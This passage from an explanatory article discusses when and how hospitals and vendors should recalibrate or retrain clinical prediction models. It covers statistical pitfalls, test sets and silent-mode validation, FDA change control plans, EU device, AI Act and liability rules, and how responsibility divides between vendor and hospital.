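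Swaminathan and colleagues therefore also oppose calls to validate every model at every site. About 5,000 US hospitals have an intensive care unit, many with fewer than five beds, and 5,000 studies of a sepsis model would take too much time and money. Validation costs less when a vendor builds the process into its software, as Epic has done for hundreds of hospitals, but small units would still have too few patients. A five-bed unit with an average stay of four days can treat at most about 450 patients a year.

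Supporters of routine recalibration also have a good argument. Wrong predictions can harm patients while staff look for the cause, which they may never find. Swaminathan and colleagues themselves describe a patient who forgoes preventive treatment because a badly calibrated model puts their risk of a heart attack at 2% when it is 40%. They also quote one group as saying that when a model's calibration numbers are significantly off, "there is a need to recalibrate the model". *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a 2026 article on diabetic kidney disease, recommends that hospitals adjust the intercept and slope when performance crosses a preset limit, then move on to partial or full retraining if needed.

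Failing to update models may also be more common than updating them too often. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models in clinical use and found that developers had updated only 13% of them after implementation, though some updates may have gone unpublished. But not every old model needs updating. In the SPARRA study, a model trained on data up to May 2014 showed no significant decline in performance when the researchers tested it on later patients up to 2017.

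The two positions are compatible if the hospital treats recalibration as a temporary repair. It could immediately correct predictions that are dangerously low, keep the original model available and set a deadline for staff to report on the cause of the error. It should be slower to lower predicted risks, because effective treatment can make a sound model appear to overestimate risk. *High Time for Pathology AI* similarly treats retraining as an option after an investigation, and recommends that every update have a documented version and a plan for returning to the previous one. The investigation requires people who understand both the data and the clinical work, and a small hospital may have to bring them in from elsewhere.

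### Chance, copied errors and lost abilities

Frequent updates can make a model fit random variation. The ward tool from the first section sees about 40 patients with the disease each month, and chance alone typically moves that number up or down by about 6. A hospital that recalibrated every month to match the latest rate would therefore shift predictions by roughly 16% even if the true rate hadn't changed. A patient with a true risk of 10% might get 8.4% one month and 11.6% the next. For a readmission model at Vanderbilt, the ratio of observed to predicted readmissions varied from month to month for two and a half years without a significant trend.

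Retraining many parameters makes this worse, as the lung transplant study showed. Waiting for more data reduces the error but leaves an outdated model in use for longer. Davis and colleagues suggest that small hospitals might monitor and update models together through regional health data exchange networks. That would give them data from more patients, but the shared model might not fit any one hospital exactly.

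Local retraining also teaches a model the hospital's mistakes. Suppose 100 patients have a fracture and the hospital's radiologists miss 20 of them, recording the X-rays as normal. The vendor's model correctly flags 15 of those 20, but the hospital counts these as false alarms. After retraining, the model misses those 15 fractures too, yet its measured specificity improves because the test labels contain the same mistakes. Epic's first sepsis model had a similar weakness, since it learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognised. Having independent specialists relabel a sample would expose the problem, but their time is expensive and they will sometimes disagree.

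Bias can enter through the choice of whom to test. If two groups each have 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have a disease, and doctors test 80% of one group and 40% of the other, they will record 80 cases in the first and 40 in the second. A model trained on these records would estimate the second group's risk at half the first's. If doctors then used its scores to decide whom to test, they would find even fewer cases in the second group. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes an extreme form of this loop in which a population disappears from the training data.

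Testing a random sample breaks the loop. Testing 200 patients from the neglected group would find about 20 cases and put the true rate between 7% and 15%, well above the recorded 4%. About 180 people without the disease would also be tested, which may be acceptable for a blood test but not for a biopsy.

Retraining can also improve a tool's average performance while making it worse for one group. Suppose it raises sensitivity from 60% to 68% for most patients but lowers it from 60% to 48% for those on dialysis. If 100 of every 1,000 patients with the disease are on dialysis, overall sensitivity rises to 66%, but the tool misses 12 more dialysis patients. Davis and colleagues call uneven changes like this over time "fairness drift", and note that hospitals lack guidance on when to pause a tool because of it. Checking each group separately before an update goes live would help, but a test with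 as few dialysis patients as the one behind the model card could easily miss the loss.

Local retraining is most likely to worsen the detection of rare conditions. If the local images used for fine-tuning include almost no examples of a condition, the network can lose the ability to detect it without any penalty during training, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a condition appears on 1 in 2,000 chest X-rays, and fine-tuning cuts the network's sensitivity for it from 80% to 20%. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.03 percentage points, and a local test on 4,000 images would contain about two cases, too few to reveal the loss.

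The hospital can reduce forgetting by mixing the vendor's older images into the training data, if the vendor can share them. It can also train only adapters, which makes the change easy to reverse but limits how far the model can adapt. With either method, the hospital still needs to check what the new version can do.

A fixed test set can show whether retraining has made a model worse. The hospital or vendor gathers cases with carefully confirmed diagnoses, never trains on them, and tests every new version on them before release. With 100 images of a rare condition, a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 20% would be obvious. The set could also include enough dialysis patients to detect a serious drop in performance for that group. If the rare condition appears in 1 in 2,000 ordinary X-rays, one hospital would need about 200,000 of them to find 100 cases, so several hospitals would probably have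 to build the set together.

For a model that predicts future illness, the test cases should come from before the tool went live or from patients whose scores the hospital withheld. In the kidney example, a test set from the first year of alerts would confirm the retrained model's 20% prediction, because it would contain the same treated patients as the training data. A set from the year before would show a risk of 40% and expose the error. But a fixed set becomes outdated as equipment, patients and treatments change, and developers who repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it will gradually fit the model to those cases. The hospital therefore has to add new cases from time to time and keep some old ones so that it can still compare versions.

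## Who may change a model and who answers for it

A hospital with enough data and a sound test set may still not be allowed to retrain its tool. If the tool is a regulated device, a regulator or outside assessor has usually approved a particular version, and a changed version may need new approval. Whoever makes the change may also take on the vendor's legal duties.

### Planned changes in the United States

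The FDA lets vendors seek approval for future changes in advance. The vendor submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. The vendor can then make the changes in an authorised plan without a new application. Congress wrote this option into law in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan have three parts, shown here with an invented plan for the ward tool.

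| Part of the plan | What it covers | Ward tool |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, its purpose and how often it may happen | Re-estimate the coefficients, at most once a year, at hospitals where sensitivity is below 50% |
| Modification protocol | How the vendor will collect data, retrain, test and release | Train on two years of local records and test on later patients; release only if sensitivity reaches 60% and specificity stays above 80% |
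| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change and of all changes together | More cases caught, but perhaps fewer among dialysis patients, so test them separately |

A plan can cover only specific changes that the vendor can test, and the device must keep its intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a vendor retrains software that finds misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays so that it also finds collapsed lungs. The new function is just as accurate, but the vendor still needs a new application because the plan did not mention collapsed lungs.

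The FDA wants vendors to compare each new version with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the ward tool's plan allowed each version to be up to 2 percentage points less sensitive than the one before. After five updates, sensitivity could fall from 60% to 50% without any version failing its test. Comparing the new version with the original would reveal the decline. If a new version fails the plan's criteria and the vendor can't resolve the problem, it must record the failure and must not release that version.

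The plan must also state whether a change will be the same everywhere or differ between hospitals, and what local conditions would justify a difference. In another FDA example, the vendor of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular condition, checks the results against patient outcomes and adverse events, and releases the new version only at the hospitals concerned. The vendor needs no new application if it follows the plan, but would need one if it made the same change and judged the results against a different reference standard.

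Fibresolve, an authorised product that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes how its vendor updated it. The new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets set for the original. The vendor put each patient's data in only one of the training, tuning and test sets, and checked that the new version was not inferior to the old one in patient subgroups. This shows that the procedure works for a vendor's own update, which is easier to control than retraining at many hospitals.

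*AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising adaptive medical AI, notes that vendors generally still lock their models after authorisation. Before buying a tool, a hospital that expects to retrain it locally should therefore ask whether it has an authorised plan for changes and whether that plan covers changes at a single site.

### When an American hospital changes the tool itself

If a vendor departs from its plan, the device is generally "adulterated and misbranded" under the law, and the FDA can have it seized or seek a court order. The legal position of a hospital that retrains a cleared device without the vendor is less clear.

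Thompson and Snyder (2023), in *FDA Oversight of AI Software Developed by Health Care Providers*, explain that licensed practitioners need not register as manufacturers if they alter devices solely for use in their own practice. The FDA has applied this exemption to doctors who share an app with colleagues in a group practice. But in 2011 it was stricter about software that stores and transfers readings from medical devices. It treated users as manufacturers if they modified such software beyond the manufacturer's specifications for clinical use, but not if they configured it according to the manufacturer's instructions.

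Thompson and Snyder think the same reasoning applies to other medical software. They doubt that the exemption protects a hospital that hires engineers to write clinical software, because state medical boards supervise doctors and are not set up to review code. They also note that the FDA has asserted authority over healthcare providers before, including hospitals that reprocess single-use devices and laboratories that design their own tests. A federal court in Texas has since weakened the laboratory precedent by striking down the FDA's rule on laboratory-developed tests in March 2025, though that case did not concern software.

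On this reading, a hospital could safely adjust the ward tool's threshold within the range the vendor's instructions allow. If it changed the coefficients without the vendor's agreement, it would risk becoming the manufacturer of an unauthorised device. Software exempt from device regulation needs no change plan, but any retrained version must still meet the exemption criteria.

### Substantial modification in the European Union

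Until August 2028, the EU's device regulations govern who may change a medical AI tool. RAPS's chapter *Artificial Intelligence* explains that vendors must get prior approval from their notified body, the outside organisation that assesses the device, for changes to its approved design. Under Article 16 of the Medical Device Regulation, anyone else, including a hospital, who modifies a marketed device in a way that may affect its compliance takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

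The AI Act will also require a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification (Article 43(4)). Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

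*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how detailed this advance description must be. The Act's idea of substantial modification also does not match any single concept in device law. A vendor could have a change approved under one regime and still be unsure whether it needs a new assessment under the other.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a policy paper from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives two examples of ordinary updates that are hard to classify. In the first, the user of a recruitment system retrains it every year on fresh data of the same kind, with slight shifts in performance between groups. In the second, the user changes only the scoring weights and the cut-off through the vendor's own settings. The paper considers it unclear whether either change counts unless the original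 assessment anticipated it, and calls for official lists of changes that do and do not count. By analogy, even moving the ward tool's threshold could raise the same doubt if the vendor had assessed only one setting.

A vendor therefore has to choose how much to include in its original assessment. Testing the ward tool with a range of thresholds and a documented method for local retraining takes more work before sale but gives hospitals more freedom to change the tool. A narrower assessment costs the vendor less but leaves that work to any hospital that wants a change.

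The Act's text, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 25*, gives three ways in which a deployer can become the provider of a high-risk system:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It makes a substantial modification, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

A hospital that retrained the ward tool outside the vendor's documented limits could fall under the second item. It would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and a new assessment, which few hospitals could arrange for one tool. The original vendor would no longer be the provider of that version but would generally still have to give the hospital information and reasonable technical access.

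Planned changes can also cause harm that these rules miss. CERRE imagines a hospital where one tool estimates the risk of surgery and a second, from another vendor, uses that estimate to set its alarms for ward patients. The first vendor recalibrates its model within its approved plan. If the model used to rate 30% of patients as high-risk and now rates 20%, one patient in ten gets looser alarm limits, although nobody has changed the alarm tool or checked whether those patients are safe. Only the hospital can see both tools, so it has to keep a list of which tools use another's output and retest the whole chain after an update.

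### Devices that a hospital makes for itself

Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation exempts devices that a health institution makes and uses only within itself from most of the regulation. They must still meet the relevant safety and performance requirements. The recitals state that the exemption is meant to cover modifying devices as well as making them, so a hospital might rely on it for a retrained model. The main conditions are that the hospital:

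- does not transfer the device to another legal entity or produce it on an industrial scale
- works under an appropriate quality management system and documents the design and performance
- publishes a declaration about the device and reviews experience from its use
- justifies why no equivalent device on the market can meet its patients' needs at the appropriate level of performance

The last condition is hard for a retrained vendor tool to meet, because the vendor's version is already on the market. A local validation showing 45% sensitivity instead of the promised 60% would help the hospital's case. That case would weaken if the vendor began to offer local retraining, since an adequate product would then be available.

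No outside body has to assess an in-house device before use, so the device would not be high-risk under the wording of Article 6(1) of the AI Act. This makes the in-house exemption attractive, but it leaves the hospital as the only organisation that checks the model before patients depend on it.

### Who pays when a changed model injures someone

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was negligent. The old rules still cover a tool sold in 2024, but a later substantial modification can bring the changed version under the new ones.

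Under Article 8, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer. A modification is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries it out, authorises it or consents to it. A vendor can therefore still face claims if a hospital retrains a model using the vendor's approved procedure, but a hospital that extracts the parameters and retrains them without permission may become liable as the manufacturer. The directive limits "putting into service" to commercial activity, so courts may have to decide whether the term covers a public hospital that changes a tool only for its own patients.

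A hospital in that position can defend itself by proving that the defect lies in a part its modification did not affect. This would be easier if it had only recalibrated the output, because anyone could inspect the two numbers it added. After full retraining, almost every parameter differs from the vendor's, so it could be very difficult to tell an inherited fault from a new one.

A vendor that controls a model's updates cannot escape liability for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of one needed for safety, merely because the defect appeared after sale. Vendors may therefore face claims for leaving a deteriorating model alone as well as for changing one badly. A contract can't remove a patient's rights under the directive, though the hospital and vendor can agree which of them ultimately pays.

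Patients can also bring negligence claims under national law. Suppose a hospital connects the ward tool to the wrong laboratory field, trains it on the resulting records and skips the test that would have revealed the mistake. The vendor may be liable for a defective product and the hospital for negligence. In the United States, both kinds of claim depend mainly on state law.

### Releasing a retrained model

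Before anyone looks at the new version's results, the hospital and vendor should agree on what would count as success. For the ward tool, they might require a sensitivity of at least 55%, up from the current 45%, with no increase in false alerts and no serious drop in performance among dialysis patients. The new version is then run on the fixed test set, which can reveal lost abilities. The FDA asks vendors how they will stop developers from learning about the test cases through repeated use. One simple way is to have a separate team hold the cases and report only whether each version passed.

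Local validation on the hospital's recent patients comes next. *Beyond One-Time Validation* (Hellmeier, Brosien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a routine that starts with existing local records, which give an answer within days. But stored records are often more complete than live ones, because they already include results that arrived late. Silent mode tests the version on data as they arrive.

During silent mode the old version stays in use, and both versions score the same patients. Suppose 120 patients have the disease over three months, and the old version flags 54 of them while the new one flags 72. The useful comparison is between the patients on whom the two versions disagree.

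| Patients with the disease | New version flags | New version misses |
|---|---|---|
| Old version flags | 48 | 6 |
| Old version misses | 24 | 42 |

If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur in about one trial in 700. After one month the split might be 8 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in about one trial in nine. The hospital should also read the records of the 6 patients whom only the old version caught, to check whether most were on dialysis.

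Comparing the old and new versions of a model may be unfair to the new one. Alerts from the old version prompt doctors to order tests, so the patients it flags are more likely to get a diagnosis. A patient whom only the new version flags may leave hospital undiagnosed and count as a false alarm. Clinicians can correct for this by reviewing a random sample of patients whom only one version flagged.

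If the new version passes, the hospital can introduce it on one ward to check whether alerts reach the right people, whether their number matches the silent-mode forecast and whether staff understand what has changed. A ward with 100 patients a month would have about four with the disease, far too few to measure sensitivity again. If the hospital chose the order of the remaining wards at random, it could also compare patients' outcomes on wards with and without the new version.

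Monitoring continues after the last ward switches over. Hellmeier and colleagues recommend checking performance on a fixed schedule, after events such as a new laboratory system or a safety incident, and whenever continuous monitoring detects a shift. Checks should be frequent at first and can become less frequent if performance is stable. They cite a commercial sepsis model whose performance changed so much during the COVID-19 pandemic that at least one large academic hospital switched it off. A yearly check could have left this change undetected for months. The US regulator's reporting system might also miss it because gradual decline is not a reportable event, as *AEGIS* points out.

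The hospital needs to be able to restore the old version quickly. It should store that version's parameters, threshold and input connections together, because old parameters with a new threshold make an untested third version. Staff should also rehearse the switch. If the laboratory has changed its units since the old version last ran, restoring it could do more harm than suspending the tool and using the fallback.

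RAPS says users of an adaptive device should know, among other things, whether they can reject a change or return to an earlier state. With a cloud product, the vendor may be the only one able to do either, so the contract should state how fast it must act. After an earlier version is restored, clinicians should recheck recent patients whose results would have differed under it.

### Why the model card must change too

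The vendor's published results describe a model that the hospital no longer uses once it has retrained it. The FDA recommends that labelling describe the version available to the user, including site-specific changes. The ward tool's new card might differ from the vendor's as follows:

| Item | Vendor's version | Local version |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 180,000 admissions to three university hospitals, 2017–2021 | The same, plus 24,000 local admissions, 2024–2025 |
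| Test | 5,000 later admissions to one of those hospitals, 200 with the disease | 3,000 later local admissions, 120 with the disease |
| Sensitivity | 60% (95% confidence interval 53–67%) | 60% (51–68%) |
| Dialysis patients with the disease whom it flagged | 12 of 20 | 7 of 12 |

The sensitivity is the same on both cards, but a doctor should not treat the local figure as a repeat of the vendor's result, because the parameters and patients were different and the test was smaller. The figure for dialysis patients is even less certain than before, with a confidence interval from 32% to 81%.

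Local retraining also makes outside research harder to use. If 50 hospitals each retrain a tool once a year, they create 50 new versions, and a published trial tests at most a few of them. The trial can still show that the vendor's training procedure tends to produce good models, but not that a particular hospital followed it correctly, so each hospital has to publish or at least record its own results. Clinicians need a short notice of the changes that affect their work, and the screen and logs should show which version produced each score.

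### Vendor, hospital or both

| | Vendor alone controls retraining | Vendor designs, hospital trains | Hospital owns the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit to local patients | Depends on the vendor's data and priorities | Good if local data are plentiful and sound | Potentially the closest, if the hospital has the skill |
| Accountability | Clearest | Shared, so the contract must divide the tasks | Mostly with the hospital |
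| Learning across sites | Vendor can compare all its customers | Hospitals share a method and can compare results | Little, unless hospitals arrange it |
| Data access | Vendor may need patient records | Records can stay at the hospital | Records stay at the hospital |
| Small hospitals | Can take part | Often have too few cases | Rarely have the staff or the cases |

Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, argues for local models in Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don’t Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022). He accepts that a model based purely on biology, such as one that estimates heart disease risk from physiological measurements, should work everywhere. But readmission also depends on how a hospital discharges patients and arranges follow-up, so he would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai. He therefore thinks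 hospitals should share "recipes", meaning methods for training and evaluating models, and each train its own. Vendors may resist because they earn more by building a model once and selling it many times.

Shah puts sepsis and mortality among the predictions that depend on local operations, and Epic's move to a sepsis model that each hospital trains is consistent with that view. But few clinical predictions are purely biological or purely operational. A lactate level reflects the patient's illness, but whether the record contains one depends on the staff. Epic's deterioration model performed well on average in outside tests without local training, so a hospital should test the vendor's version before assuming that it needs its own. Shah agrees that hospitals must test whatever they buy or build, and that every model must work across ethnic groups and over time.

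Hellmeier and colleagues also want repeated local validation and fine-tuning, but they keep the vendor in charge of changes. They argue that hospitals can measure performance and stop using a poor tool, but lack the technical access and regulatory standing to fine-tune a model alone. Ideally, the training would run on the hospital's computers so that patient records need not leave. Most of the authors are affiliated with x-cardiac, a company in this market, and so have an interest in vendor control, but their argument about access and regulation is correct for most commercial devices. The proposal also depends on getting confirmed diagnoses with little effort, ideally automatically, which would be hard for any disease that requires experts to review each record.

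RAPS gives an example of how the work could be divided. A hospital starts recording two more blood markers of infection, which its sepsis tool could use. The manufacturer has already shown that they are valid inputs and has written a protocol for adding them. The hospital trains its local model within that protocol, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the device. Because each side may otherwise assume that the other has done the checking, a contract for such an arrangement should name who checks the input connections, confirms the diagnoses, approves the release and can order a return to the old version.

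Vendor control makes it easier to learn across sites, because a vendor can see that an update failed at three hospitals before a fourth installs it. But large collections of records do not produce usable tools by themselves. In *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI*, Kukhareva, Gouripeddi and colleagues (2026) found 23 national networks of patient records in the United States. Epic Cosmos, the largest network run by a record-system vendor, holds data on more than 200 million people. Of 34 studies that built models from these networks, only four reported a model in use or tested prospectively in real care. One barrier was the need for local recalibration, and vendors control access to the networks they run.

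For a large hospital with sound data, it is usually best for the vendor to design the model and the hospital to train it, provided the vendor's plan or assessment covers this training. The hospital gets a closer fit without having to become a device manufacturer. Full ownership makes more sense where no adequate product exists, such as for a rare disease treated at a specialist centre with its own data scientists.

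Small hospitals need a simpler arrangement. According to the trade publication 24x7, the American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to address the lack of infrastructure and resources at rural and safety-net hospitals, which serve many poor patients. Even with more money, a small hospital would have too few patients to test a model quickly. One with a tenth of the ward tool's patients would need two and a half years of silent mode to see 120 cases of the disease. It would do better to let the vendor retrain the model, limit its own changes to the threshold or a cautious recalibration, and pool its test results with similar hospitals. If those hospitals wanted to share one retrained model in the EU, a vendor would usually have to take responsibility for it, because the in-house exemption does not allow separate legal entities to pass a device between them.
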